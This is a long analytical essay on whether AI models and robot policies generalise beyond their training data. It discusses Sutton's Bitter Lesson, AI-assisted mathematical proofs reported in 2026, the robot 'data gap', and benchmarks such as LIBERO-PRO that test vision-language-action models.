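Whether the claim is true depends on what counts as correlational data. In the grasping example, operators who chose their grips by habit would leave a log with the same columns as operators who chose by coin toss, but only the coin-toss log would show the grip's effect directly. If both logs count as correlational, the claim is true but doesn't answer Pearl, whose objection concerns how the operators chose their grips. If only the habit log counts, the claim is false of people, because they drop, push and taste things from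 infancy.

Felin and Holweg (2024) base an account of human thinking on this difference. They argue that people use causal theories to decide what to try, and so generate data that did not exist before. Their example is powered heavier-than-air flight. Attempts before 1903 had failed, so anyone extrapolating from them would have expected another failure. The Wright brothers instead built a small wind tunnel and measured the lift on dozens of model wings.

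Felin and Holweg call AI largely backward-looking and imitative by comparison. That is a fairly good description of a model trained only to predict text. It doesn't fit a system that writes a step of a proof, runs a program to check it and tries something else when the check fails, because the checks give the system new data from its own attempts. Defenders of general ability would make a stronger case by pointing to such systems than by insisting that all learning is correlational.

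### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made the historical case for general methods in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He found the same pattern several times in seventy years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first. Then progress levels off, and a simpler method that can use far more computation overtakes the program.

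The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode what good players understand. Twenty years later, a Go program succeeded by combining search with learning from games it played against itself. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers once wrote programs to look for edges and cylinders, but later replaced them with neural networks that learn their own features.

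Sutton attributes this to the falling price of computation. If the price halves every two years, the same budget buys about 1,000 times as much after twenty years. A researcher's knowledge of Go grows far more slowly. He expects attempts to program in our ideas about space, objects or other agents to fall behind in the same way, and recommends building in only the methods a system needs to discover such things itself.

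In the essay, Sutton recommends search and learning rather than training on ever more human data, though people often cite it in support of the latter. Learning played only a small part in the 1997 chess program, and a Go program that plays itself makes its own examples and receives an exact result at the end of every game. Sutton wants agents that can "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", but a newly pretrained language model contains a great deal of what people have discovered. Behaviour cloning is even further from his ideal. His history is also a selection of successes, and some human knowledge survived even in those. For example, vision networks long kept convolution, which builds in the assumption that a feature looks the same wherever it appears in the image.

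So the lesson supports the present systems to the extent that they search and learn from the results. They have done this most successfully in mathematics.

### Proofs that no training text contained

In February, Leiter (2026) asked informed readers about the *Nature* article in *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* One replied that language models can interpolate but not extrapolate, and that there was no reason to expect original proofs from them. At that time, the open problems they had solved were mostly minor. By November, when Understanding AI wrote *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, their solutions included a well-known Erdős conjecture about unit distances (May), the Navier-Stokes problem (September) and 706 results that OpenAI released together in October.

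Two proofs from November are especially useful here, because people have described how the AI systems found them. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed the problem behind the earlier one in 2008. It concerns how many times a computer has to look at its input. After T looks, the probability that a quantum computer answers "yes" is a polynomial in the input bits, of degree at most 2T. The conjecture, roughly stated, is this:

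if a low-degree polynomial with values between 0 and 1 varies a lot, at least one bit has a large influence on it

No single bit has much influence on the average of 1,000 bits, since flipping one changes the average by only 0.001. But the average also varies little, and on random inputs it is nearly always within 0.05 of one half. If the conjecture is true, an ordinary computer can imitate the quantum one on most inputs by repeatedly reading the most influential remaining bit until the polynomial almost stops varying. On random data, the quantum computer would then never have an exponential advantage in the number of looks it needs.

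The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved the conjecture with a research system that ran an unreleased Anthropic model. Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026) describes the key step as a new inequality, which the system obtained by using determinants to pair binary inputs in a special way. The proof builds on earlier work by Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer. The system completed the proof on the third day. Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) reports that David Turturean of PSI built the system, set the problem and reviewed the paper, but AI models wrote the mathematical statements, the first draft and the version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

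Aaronson's own remarks show how quickly this changed. In September 2025 he wrote that AI could help an expert get unstuck but almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper (quoted in Willison, 2025). In August 2026 he wrote that an internal OpenAI model had solved ten more significant open problems (Aaronson, 2026). UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem* reports that three months later he accepted the proof of his own conjecture after other researchers had explained it to him.

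On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The hypothesis describes where the zeta function equals zero, and it implies a tight limit on how irregular the prime numbers can be. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the standard estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, and several independent checking programs accepted it. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the work took about six weeks.

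*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by Zvi, quotes a letter in which Alpöge explains who contributed what. The proof grew out of Sergei Stepanov's argument for a related problem, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method is to build a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution to be counted. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a zero repeated M times, there are at most D/M solutions. Repeated zeros show up in derivatives, but a whole number such as 12 has no derivative. Alpöge had a simpler case in which two ideas together got round this problem, and he steered the work towards a similar situation for the primes. That led him and Claude to try imitating the repeated zeros with a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested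 how long the chain should be, and Alpöge says it far outpaced him near the end.

Neither PSI's research system nor Claude, working with Alpöge, could have produced these results by replay, the lowest of the four levels of reproduction, because there was no proof to copy. Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had privately shared a long draft on the Riemann hypothesis, but Zvi says that it took a different approach and that Masullo himself described it as far from ready.

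They exclude interpolation too, if that means blending the answers to similar problems. A blend of two essays may be a passable essay, but Lean would reject a proof with even one bad step. In a looser, geometric sense, an input counts as interpolation if it lies inside the region that the training data cover. As one of Leiter's readers pointed out, that sense is of little use for large networks, because almost everything new lies outside the region. If an input has a 99% chance of being within the training range on each of 1,000 independent features, it has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of being within range on all of them.

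Both systems may have recombined known ideas. Mathematicians who analyzed OpenAI's October proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, found many familiar ideas in it. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford says that the full proof seems to use "completely different ingredients", while his colleague James Maynard thinks it is too early to distinguish new concepts from existing techniques. PSI's inequality is new, but pairings and determinants are old tools. So the fourth claim, that even the apparently new strategies came from the data, also remains open for both systems.

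Even so, the results greatly weaken the criticism that "it only recombines". Terence Tao told an interviewer in March that mathematicians prized the Riemann hypothesis partly because they were fairly sure it needed a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If recombining known techniques was enough after all, then recombination can do much more than critics expected. The proof also belongs in the superhuman tier that Chen and colleagues did not require, though Claude reached it with Alpöge's guidance.

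### From proofs to hands

None of this shows that a robot policy does more than replay its recordings. The systems that found the proofs could reason for days, discard failed attempts with almost no loss and rely on an exact check. A robot that takes 30 seconds per attempt can make at most 2,880 attempts in a day, and it can't undo a failure such as breaking a glass. A simulator allows many more attempts, but it only approximates friction and soft cloth, so a grasp that works there may fail on the real object. A proof that Lean accepts needs no further test against the world. According to UA.News, PSI's chief executive, Matt Pines, contrasts this with physics, where people have to confirm computed results by experiment.

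Mathematicians also write their methods down. Chen and colleagues answer the objection that language models know only words by calling language humanity's most powerful tool for compressing knowledge about reality. That is a good answer for mathematics, but a weaker one where people leave what they know unwritten. Leiter, a law professor, says that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges, because they train on written decisions and miss the unwritten reasons behind them. Physical skills have a similar gap, since very little text records how hard fingertips should press on a wet glass.

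Cameras record more of this, but images are harder to learn from by prediction. LeCun (2026) recalls working for at least ten years on systems that predict what happens next in a video, hoping they would learn that the world is three-dimensional and that objects move independently. He was surprised that a simple form of prediction worked so well for text. One likely reason for the difference is that a language model can assign a probability to every possible next token, but nobody can list every possible next image. A model that instead predicts the average of the possible images produces a blur.

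If motor ability is separable from general intelligence, as the reply about Hawking holds, then a language model's general intelligence is no reason to expect dexterity from a robot. Pretraining on text and images has clearly helped robots recognise things. Web data helped π0.5 with unfamiliar kinds of object but made almost no difference with familiar ones, which required the same movements.

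## The view that robots lack the data and need engineering as well

A robot still has to learn its movements from recordings, which are far scarcer than text and images. In the *Science Robotics* editorial *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, Goldberg (2025) measured the shortage in years and proposed a way around it. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, co-founded Ambi Robotics, which makes package-sorting machines, so he has practical experience of the problem and a commercial interest in his solution.

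### The 100,000-year gap

Goldberg calculated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. Training a robot requires video paired with motor commands, and the largest teleoperated dataset reported at the time held about one year of it.

The larger figure is plausible. Someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would read 13 trillion words, or roughly 17 trillion tokens, in 100,000 years. The biggest models train on tens of trillions of tokens, according to *How to Train Your Robot*, an October 2026 overview from Construction Physics.

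Goldberg adds, not very seriously, that at current rates of data collection a general-purpose robot will be ready in 100,000 years. But a hundred times as many robots and operators would collect data a hundred times as fast. More importantly, he assumes that robots need as much data as language models do. In an interview in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he said they would need much more, because physical skills are more complex. That may be true, but it is a guess. Robots that start from a model pretrained on the web also have less left to learn from recordings.

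### Where robot data could come from

Data from teleoperation match the robot best, because they are recorded on the robot that will use them. But teleoperation is slow. Goldberg compares it to puppeteering, with an operator folding the same towel over and over, and eight hours of work yields at most eight hours of data. Construction Physics adds that every station needs a robot as well as a person, that operators often can't feel what the gripper is touching, and that only a fraction of the recordings are useful. The robots also seldom travel far, so the data tend to cover few places and tasks. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) gives this as a reason for collecting data without robots.

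Simulation is far cheaper. OpenAI taught a robotic hand to solve a Rubik's Cube with the equivalent of 13,000 years of simulated practice. Robots can also learn to walk, fly or do backflips in simulation, but simulators model contact and friction only roughly, which matters much more when a robot handles objects. Goldberg points out that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. OpenAI's engineers couldn't model the robotic hand accurately, so they randomly varied quantities such as friction in the simulation, hoping the real values would fall within the range.

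Internet video is an obvious source of more data, but its flat pictures don't give the exact path of a fingertip in three dimensions. YouTube alone holds about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people cooking or folding laundry. Software can track hands approximately, but in 2025 Goldberg did not expect anyone to recover precise motions in the foreseeable future.

The remaining source of data is robots that already have jobs. Factories run thousands of them around the clock, but their owners save little of the data, and a welding robot makes much the same movements all day. General-purpose robots would produce varied data if they existed, but developers need such data to build them in the first place.

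### Engineering first

Goldberg proposes to break this circle by making robots useful through what he calls good old-fashioned engineering and letting them collect data while they work. This engineering uses explicit models of geometry and physics, divided into modules that engineers can test, repair and replace separately. Learned models handle the parts that engineers can't write down.

A package-sorting robot, for example, might use a learned model to decide where to grip a parcel, then leave the rest to calculation. Inverse kinematics works out the joint angles that put the gripper at the chosen point. If the arm has two 50 cm segments and the point is 80 cm from the shoulder, the angle θ at the elbow follows from the law of cosines:

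cos θ = (50² + 50² − 80²) / (2 × 50 × 50) = −0.28, so θ ≈ 106°

The same formula works for every point the arm can reach and requires no demonstrations. A second module plans a path around obstacles, and a third corrects the arm when it drifts off the path. If parcels start hitting the edge of a bin, an engineer can check the planner without retraining anything.

Engineering should save the most data on tasks that require the most precision. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained policies to put pegs into holes in simulation. The number of demonstrations required grew faster than exponentially as the clearance approached a limit that depended on the robot's sensors and the quality of the demonstrations. They note that classical control had reached high precision with no demonstrations. But classical control requires the positions of objects. The demonstrations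 in this experiment came from a conventional program, which received the exact position of every object from the simulator. The policies had to work from camera images, as a real robot would.

Goldberg gives Waymo and his own company, Ambi, as examples of the remedy. Waymo's robotaxis call on remote human operators in unfamiliar situations. Goldberg's evidence about Ambi is stronger, because he had only been told that Waymo combines learned models with conventional engineering. Over four years, Ambi's machines sorted more than 100 million packages and recorded 22 years of data, or about seven seconds per package. A machine drops a package a few times an hour, so it probably fails less than once in a hundred attempts. In what Goldberg calls a data flywheel, Ambi used the data to improve its sorting and then to develop machines that stack packages, which is a rather different skill.

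He accepts Sutton's Bitter Lesson and expects learned models to eventually surpass conventional methods and produce general-purpose robots. In the interview he said that capable humanoid robots would not arrive within ten years, and he worries that investors and the public won't wait that long. A robot that earns money sorting parcels can keep collecting data in the meantime.

### The debate in Atlanta

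In May 2025 Goldberg moderated a debate at a large robotics conference in Atlanta on whether data will solve robotics and automation, with three speakers on each side. *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) is a written version of the debate, published alongside Goldberg's editorial. The speakers defended assigned positions. According to *Will Data Solve Robotics?* (2025), a roboticist's notes on the video, all six personally favoured some mixture of data and models.

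Daniela Rus of MIT argued for data. She said that physics gives clean models of controlled settings, but that their assumptions fail elsewhere and nobody can write a first-principles model of folding laundry. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes how her laboratory records volunteers as they cook, including their gaze and fingertip pressure, so that robots can learn what to do when an ingredient slips. Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech, who also argued for data, said that robotics had split into communities with separate methods and that data gave them a common foundation. He wanted experiments first and theory later for complex tasks, but he also reported that robots trained only on raw data struggled with unusual cases that a physics-based model could have anticipated.

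Russ Tedrake, also of MIT, gave the most concrete evidence. His team trained a two-armed robot with simple grippers to core and slice apples, and it adjusted its grip and cuts to each apple's size, shape and firmness. Engineers used to program by hand how a robot should recover from mistakes, but Tedrake's robots began to recover without such programming as they trained on more demonstrations of more tasks. He compared this ability to common sense.

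The apple example is evidence against the idea that someone must write code for every exception. It is weaker evidence that the robot worked out its recoveries itself, because people who demonstrate tasks by remote control also fumble and correct themselves. A larger set of demonstrations is therefore likely to contain more recoveries to copy.

On the other side, Leslie Kaelbling of MIT warned of systems that "work, until they suddenly don't". She described intelligence as a combination of prior knowledge and data, which makes the motion a question of how much of each a robot should have. Aude Billard of the Swiss university EPFL argued that students need good examples rather than more of them, and that a new recording helps only if it contains new information. She considered it wasteful to keep collecting more data. Frank Park of Seoul National University objected to the cost of computing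 and the tedium of collecting data, and said that a system that handles more than 99% of cases can still be dangerous in the rest.

Park's point matters more for some jobs than for others. Ambi can tolerate a few dropped parcels an hour. Goldberg recalled a demonstration in which a lightweight robot, using only conventional models, shaved the roboticist Sami Haddadin with a sharp razor. Goldberg jokingly suggested a learned version for the following year.

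Someone in the audience asked about synthetic data. This data comes from a simulator, which is a physics model that engineers wrote, so a policy trained in simulation depends on conventional engineering even if the policy itself contains none. Most working robots combine learning and engineering more than the debate on stage suggested.

### The estimate a year later

One roboticist left Atlanta convinced that the data-driven approach would succeed, mainly because data was getting cheap to collect. In *Maybe Data Really is All You Need* he gives the example of a mobile robot kit with four arms that costs little more than $30,000, about the price of a single arm when he was a student. Other teams had collected data without a robot, by giving people a hand-held gripper with a camera on it.

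The second method is the one that spread. Xiaomi used hand-held grippers, and Generalist AI, which later made GEN-1.5, has people wear pincers called "data hands", according to Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026). In November 2025, Generalist reported 270,000 hours of data in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, with 10,000 more arriving each week, and declared that robotics was "no longer limited by data". Five months later, its *GEN-1* reported over half a million hours. Larger collections of video of people followed. *HumanNet* (Deng and Zhou, 2026) described a million hours, much of it from the internet. Dyna Robotics (2026) trained a model on more than a million hours of first-person video, and NVIDIA announced a dataset that adds 3D tracking of the hands. NVIDIA has a million hours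 and made a tenth of them public, according to O'Shei (2026) in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*. Scale AI had gathered more than 100,000 hours with robots in 2025, according to Davison in *The data gap that's holding back robotics*.

| Collection | What it records | Hours | Years | Factor short of 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest teleoperated set known to Goldberg, 2025 | Robots | 9,000 | 1 | 100,000 |
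| Scale AI, 2025 | Robots | 100,000 | 11 | 8,800 |
| Xiaomi, 2026 | People with hand-held grippers | 100,000 | 11 | 8,800 |
| Ambi, over four years | Robots sorting packages | 190,000 | 22 | 4,500 |
| Generalist, April 2026 | People wearing pincers | 500,000 | 57 | 1,750 |
| HumanNet, Dyna and NVIDIA, 2026 (each) | People on video | 1,000,000 | 114 | 880 |

These are calendar years. Dyna advertises its million hours as 170 years, but that counts only the hours a person is awake.

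Even the largest collections are hundreds of times too small by Goldberg's measure, and he repeated the argument in January 2026 in Goldberg and Euchner (2026), *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap*. But he compares them with the data used to train a 2025 model. GPT-3, which could already do many language tasks in 2020, learned from about 300 billion tokens, which would take about 1,700 years to read non-stop. A million hours is about one-fifteenth of that.

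Most of the new hours aren't robot data by Goldberg's definition, because they contain no motor commands, but they still help robots. On three tasks, including folding boxes and packing phones, Generalist's model trained from scratch had an average success rate of 19%, while its first pretrained model averaged 64%. The later GEN-1 reached 99% with about an hour of robot data for each task. GEN-1 had improved training methods as well as more data, so the comparison between the first two models is better evidence of the effect of pretraining.

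Goldberg's four sources did not include grippers and pincers that people carry. These record the motion of the fingers directly, which avoids the difficulty of reconstructing it from video, and they don't require a robot that is already good at something. This weakens the case for engineering as a way to get data, but has little effect on the case for it as a way to get reliable robots. Dyna Robotics reported that its new model had a pass rate of 87% at one customer's site, far below the rate Ambi's parcel sorters seem to achieve, though the work is different.

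### What an hour is worth

The total hours of training data don't show how varied the data is. OpenAI's 13,000 years of simulated practice all involved one hand and one toy. The blog post *Scaling Blind* makes the same point about video, where an hour of one person folding shirts counts as much as an hour spread over a hundred kitchens.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Open-HumanWAM*, measured the difference. They pretrained models on first-person video of people, gave each model the same robot demonstrations in simulation, and tested it in familiar and altered scenes. They started with two 100-hour sets of video, one covering 62 tasks and the other 2,288, and added hours until both had grown into the same 5,000-hour collection. The narrow set therefore gained new tasks and places as it grew. Success rose faster for the set that started narrow, which the researchers take as a reason to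 expand variety along with hours. Because both sets ended at the same point, the faster rise also means that success started lower for the narrow set. The fitted slopes imply that, with 100 hours each, the narrow set trailed by about 8 percentage points in scenes with new backgrounds.

The quality of the data matters too. Ma and colleagues began with 104,000 hours of it and kept 50,000, removing stretches where the hands were out of view, the tracking jumped or nobody was doing anything. Information about movement mattered even more. A model trained on 1,000 hours of video with no hand motions to predict succeeded 13% of the time in scenes with new backgrounds. This rose to 35% when the model also learned to predict hand motions for half of the same video, which supports Goldberg's point that pictures alone leave out much of what a robot needs. The hand motions in this test came from a dataset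 that tracked people's hands as they worked. But about four-fifths of the full 50,000 hours is internet video with estimated hand motions, and success in altered scenes kept rising up to that size, so rough estimates seem more useful than he expected. In a separate test, the researchers used plain geometry, of the kind Goldberg wants engineers to keep using, to convert motions from different sources to the same coordinate axes, and success rose from 43% to 52%.

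More hours do help, but each added hour helps less than the one before. Ma and colleagues fitted the line

success rate = a + b × log₁₀(hours)

so going from 100 to 1,000 hours raises success by as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. *EgoScale* (2026) reports the same kind of relationship between hours of human video and prediction error. In Ma and colleagues' hardest test, with clutter and changed lighting, one design rose from 21.5% at 100 hours to 42.9% at 50,000. If that trend continued, 90% would take about five million years of video, which makes Goldberg's 100,000 look modest. But their finished model scored 69% in this kind of test after pretraining on the same 50,000 hours, and a redesigned one that also learned from robot recordings scored 85%. Changes in design and in the kind of data achieved what more hours of the same would have taken millennia to do.

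How useful an hour of human video is compared with an hour of robot data evidently depends on how much of each a model already has. Deng and Zhou found that 1,000 hours of human video prepared a model about as well as 100 hours from a real robot, judging by prediction error. At that ratio, a million hours of human video would be equivalent to 11 years of robot data. But an earlier comparison, which Ma and colleagues describe, found human video more useful even hour for hour. *UniWAM* (2026) reports that adding human data to robot data hindered learning when both sets were small and helped when they were large. When Ma and colleagues added 45,900 hours of human data to 14,600 hours of robot data, success on 20 real tasks without further training rose from 20% to 30.5%.

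Robots trained on large amounts of data can also still fail at particular skills. Dyna's publicity featured a rise in success from 20% to between 80% and 90%, but *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* points out that this was on one manufacturing task, and that the average over 14 tasks reached only 53%. In *GE-Act 2.0* (2026), success on unfamiliar tasks rose from 17% with 300 hours of training data to 44% with 30,000 hours and showed no sign of levelling off, but tasks with zips failed in all 240 trials, whatever the amount of data.

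Video lacks some information, no matter how much of it is collected. O'Shei notes that it contains neither touch nor the forces at the joints. Hao-Shu Fang, who built a dataset of 110,000 robot recordings with force sensors, sound and touch, told Davison that such signals let a model learn when contact begins and how to adjust to it. His tasks include plugging in a USB cable. A camera may show the plug touching the socket, but not how hard the hand is pushing.

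## Whether robots do more than repeat their demonstrations

Testing a robot only on tasks that people have recorded for it can't show that it has learned anything beyond the recordings, even if it succeeds often. Until late 2025, the most widely used test of vision-language-action models worked this way. When researchers altered the test, several well-known models scored zero on parts of it. Six months later, Physical Intelligence showed a robot folding shirts, although its training data contained no recording of that robot folding laundry.

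### Swapping the objects

LIBERO is a collection of 130 simulated tasks in which a one-armed robot moves things like bowls and groceries. Each task comes with 50 human demonstrations. Researchers usually test on 40 of the tasks, with 50 attempts at each, and by 2025 many models succeeded more than 90% of the time. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, objected that the tests were nearly copies of the training tasks. They write a task as

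T = (l, e, G), where e = (W, O, R₀)

Here l is the instruction and G is the condition for success. The environment e consists of the surroundings W, the objects O and their starting positions R₀. In the standard test, only R₀ differs from training, and the difference is too small for a person to notice. A policy can therefore get a nearly perfect score by learning one path for each task.

LIBERO-PRO makes larger changes, usually one at a time. It restyles the objects, swaps their positions, rewords the instruction or moves the scene to new surroundings. It can also change the task itself, so that the robot has to handle a different object in a familiar scene. All of the altered tasks are meant to be physically possible. Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, list the leaderboard scores, which average as follows over the four groups of tasks:

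| Model | Restyled objects | Reworded instruction | New surroundings | Swapped positions | Changed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 93% | 97% | 68% | 0% | 0% |
| π0 | 91% | 91% | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 96% | 96% | 53% | 21% | 1% |

The drop to 0% that made the benchmark well known thus comes mainly from two of the five changes. This pattern is good evidence that the models replay their demonstrations. They nearly always succeed when someone changes a bottle's appearance or rewords the request, since the demonstrated path still works, but they mostly fail when the bottle is somewhere else and that path is wrong.

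Zhou and colleagues also altered a task in which the robot puts a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they replaced the dressing with alphabet soup, the robot grasped the soup. When they removed the dressing, the robot closed its gripper on the empty spot. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the robot still fetched the dressing. A policy that ignores its instructions will also do well when someone rewords them, so high scores on reworded instructions are little evidence that a policy understands language. In another test, a model could put a bowl on a stove and could turn on the stove, but failed when given both tasks in one instruction, which is about the simplest form of recombination.

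However, at least one model did more than replay its demonstrations. Singh and Kanjilal tested π0.5 after moving the target object by measured distances. It succeeded 91% of the time when the object was 7 cm from its usual place, about 60% at 14 cm, 10% at 28 cm and never at 35 cm. The gripper on LIBERO's robot opens about 8 cm, so a path aimed at the old position would miss an object 7 cm away. π0.5 must therefore have adjusted its movements over short distances, either by interpolating or by retrieving a recording in which something else stood nearby.

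The scores for changed tasks are less reliable than those for swapped positions. Singh and Kanjilal noticed that LIBERO-PRO's usual software reads the instruction from a file name, and the file name stays the same when the task changes. A policy could then receive the old instruction and fail the test for obeying it. In a discussion thread about the benchmark, someone reported that π0.5 succeeded 4% of the time with the instruction from the file name and 26% of the time with the correct one. Singh and Kanjilal could not establish which instructions the leaderboard models had received. But even 26% is poor for a model that succeeds about 97% of the time on the original tasks. The error also doesn't affect the position test, because the instruction there stays the same.

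### Why a policy can ignore its instructions

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, trace the problem to an imbalance in the data. A ten-second demonstration may contain 500 different images, each with its own action, but only one sentence. If a scene always appears with the same task, the images are enough to predict the action:

π(a | o, c) = π(a | o)

where c is the instruction. A policy that ignores c then fits the demonstrations as well as one that follows it. The recordings can't show whether the operator fetched the dressing because someone asked for it or because that is what always happens in this scene. Only a scene with two possible tasks would make the instruction matter.

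Their remedy is to use only images and actions to train the part of the model that produces movements, then add language. They argue that a policy that already moves sensibly has less need for shortcuts once language is added. Their best version averaged 27% on the position and task changes, compared with 11% for π0.5. They also tested LangForce, a method that pushes the policy to rely on its instructions. It did better than π0.5 on changed tasks but worse when the objects moved, so relying more on language isn't enough by itself.

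Singh and Kanjilal changed the data instead. They cut LIBERO's demonstrations into phases, such as approaching, grasping and placing, and attached each phase to the object involved. Then they moved the objects around the simulated table and recalculated the gripper's path:

new gripper pose = new object pose × (old object pose)⁻¹ × old gripper pose

A pose is a position and an orientation, written as a matrix. The formula keeps the gripper in the same relation to the object wherever the object goes. If the operator grasped a bottle 3 cm below its cap, the gripper grasps it there in the new recording too. The researchers ran each new path in the simulator and kept those that completed the task. They made 132,610 training recordings from LIBERO's 6,500 human demonstrations. They also gave their policy, RageVLA, a list of the objects its vision system had detected and their positions.

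RageVLA succeeded 59% of the time with swapped positions and 52% with changed tasks. To test whether it was using the positions or replaying paths that happened to fit, Singh and Kanjilal shuffled the positions in its list without changing the camera images. In LIBERO's original layouts, where replay would work best, success fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, so the policy was evidently moving towards the positions on its list. This is stronger evidence against replay than the success rates are, because it shows what the movements depended on.

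It doesn't show more than interpolation, though. The new recordings put objects all over the table, so a swapped layout falls within the range they cover. The changed tasks may involve some recombination, but on two of the four groups RageVLA did slightly worse than π0.5 had done with the correct instructions. RageVLA also did poorly where its data had no variety. Singh and Kanjilal had not varied the look of the objects, and on LIBERO-PRO's longest tasks with restyled objects, RageVLA succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 92% for π0.5.

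RageVLA still learned by imitating successful recordings, so imitation doesn't always lead to replay. The narrow data seem to have caused much of the problem, although Singh and Kanjilal did not test the varied recordings and the list of positions separately.

### Changes that leave the movement alone

Results are better on a related benchmark, *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), which has 10,030 altered versions of the standard tasks, with changes to the camera angle, lighting, background, image noise, instruction wording, object layout and the robot's starting pose. Without training on any of these changes, OpenVLA succeeded 15.6% of the time and a later version, OpenVLA-OFT, 69.6%. Several newer models trained only on the standard tasks have scored about the same as OpenVLA-OFT. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports 69.2%, *PLaW-VLA* (2026) 72.7%, and *MemoryVLA++* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) 73.1%. *RoboSeed*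 (2026) reports a higher score of 80.0% for one model, and *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) reports 82.5% for another.

The averages combine very different success rates for different kinds of change. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 93% of the time with new backgrounds, 56% with new camera angles and 32% when the arm started in a different pose. Larger changes also lowered success, with Leap-VLA falling from 80% at the easiest of five levels to 53% at the hardest.

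Most of these changes affect what the robot sees and leave the required movement much as it was, so a policy that recognises the scene despite a new tablecloth can succeed by replaying a recording. This probably explains why π0.5's score falls much less on LIBERO-Plus than on LIBERO-PRO. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports drops of 11 and almost 44 percentage points, respectively, from the standard test. A 70% average on LIBERO-Plus is therefore weak evidence against replay. The changed starting pose is a better test, because the arm has to begin with a movement that the demonstrations may not contain.

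Training on altered scenes can make a model more robust to some changes and less robust to others. When Shi and colleagues added LIBERO-Plus's training data, their model's success rate rose from 36% to 97% with new camera angles, but fell from 69% to 50% with new starting poses and from 89% to 71% with reworded instructions.

### Robots with no demonstrations to repeat

Tang and colleagues used no robot demonstrations. They started with a reasoning model that had already learned from text and images, then trained it by reinforcement learning in simulation, rewarding it only for completing the task. At each turn the model receives camera images, reasons in words and chooses where the gripper should go next. A conventional controller then moves the arm. The model succeeded 74.4% of the time on the standard LIBERO tasks, 57.5% when positions were swapped and 57.4% when the tasks were changed.

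They compare that last figure with 0.75% for π0.5, which comes from the doubtful leaderboard scores. The advantage is about half as large against the 26% from the discussion thread, but still considerable. The model also succeeded in 18 of 30 trials on a real two-armed robot it had never controlled, while the same model without the robot training failed all 30.

The reasoning is slow, taking about 4.3 seconds per move even on a very fast chip. When the researchers cut it by about three quarters, success on the standard tasks fell from 74% to 22%. This fits the earlier observation that Chollet's criticism applies best to a network that answers in a single pass. The model had no recorded robot movements to replay, but its reasoning presumably recombines a great deal of what it learned from text and images.

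Another approach is to have a language model write a program for each task. *ASPIRE* (2026) reports 95% success on changed tasks with groceries, but only 45% on another group that includes opening drawers and putting wine on a rack. Policies that output movements directly have also improved. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) reports an average of 45% over LIBERO-PRO's position and task changes, compared with 11% for π0.5. The zero scores of 2025 therefore reflected certain models trained on certain data, not a limit on what robots could learn.

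### Richer prompts in π0.7

π0.7, the model that Ai and colleagues described in April 2026, controls real robots and learned from a much wider range of data. That data included failed attempts and recordings made by earlier policies, some of which had improved through reinforcement learning. So "demonstration" is already too narrow a word for what it could repeat.

Its main novelty is the prompt that accompanies each recording. Besides the labels for speed, quality and mistakes, the prompt can include the overall task, such as peeling vegetables, the current step ("pick up the peeler"), and pictures of what the robot's cameras should soon show. When the robot is working, a separate image model with 14 billion parameters generates these goal pictures. It generates new ones when the step changes or after four seconds, whichever comes first.

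A phrase like "open the fridge door" leaves out how the gripper should take hold of the handle, which a picture can show. Pictures also simplify what the policy has to learn. It only needs to find the movement that leads from the present view to the desired one, and the same short movement may occur in many tasks. Ai and colleagues included pictures in only a quarter of the training examples and randomly left out other parts of the prompt, so that the policy could also work without them.

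The step-by-step instructions may help with the imbalance that Xu and colleagues describe. If the instruction changes several times during one recording, the policy may be more likely to learn to use it. Ai and colleagues didn't test this explanation separately, but they did test whether π0.7 could follow instructions that went against its data.

In the demonstrations of a table-clearing task, rubbish goes in a bin and dishes go in a tub. The researchers asked the robot to do the reverse with seven dishes or utensils and five pieces of rubbish, and gave a point for each object put in the requested place. A policy that repeated the usual sorting would score zero. π0.7 scored much higher than π0.5 and its successor π0.6, so it was not simply repeating its demonstrations. The robot could already grasp these objects and drop them into either container, so the result is best described as a recombination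 of existing skills.

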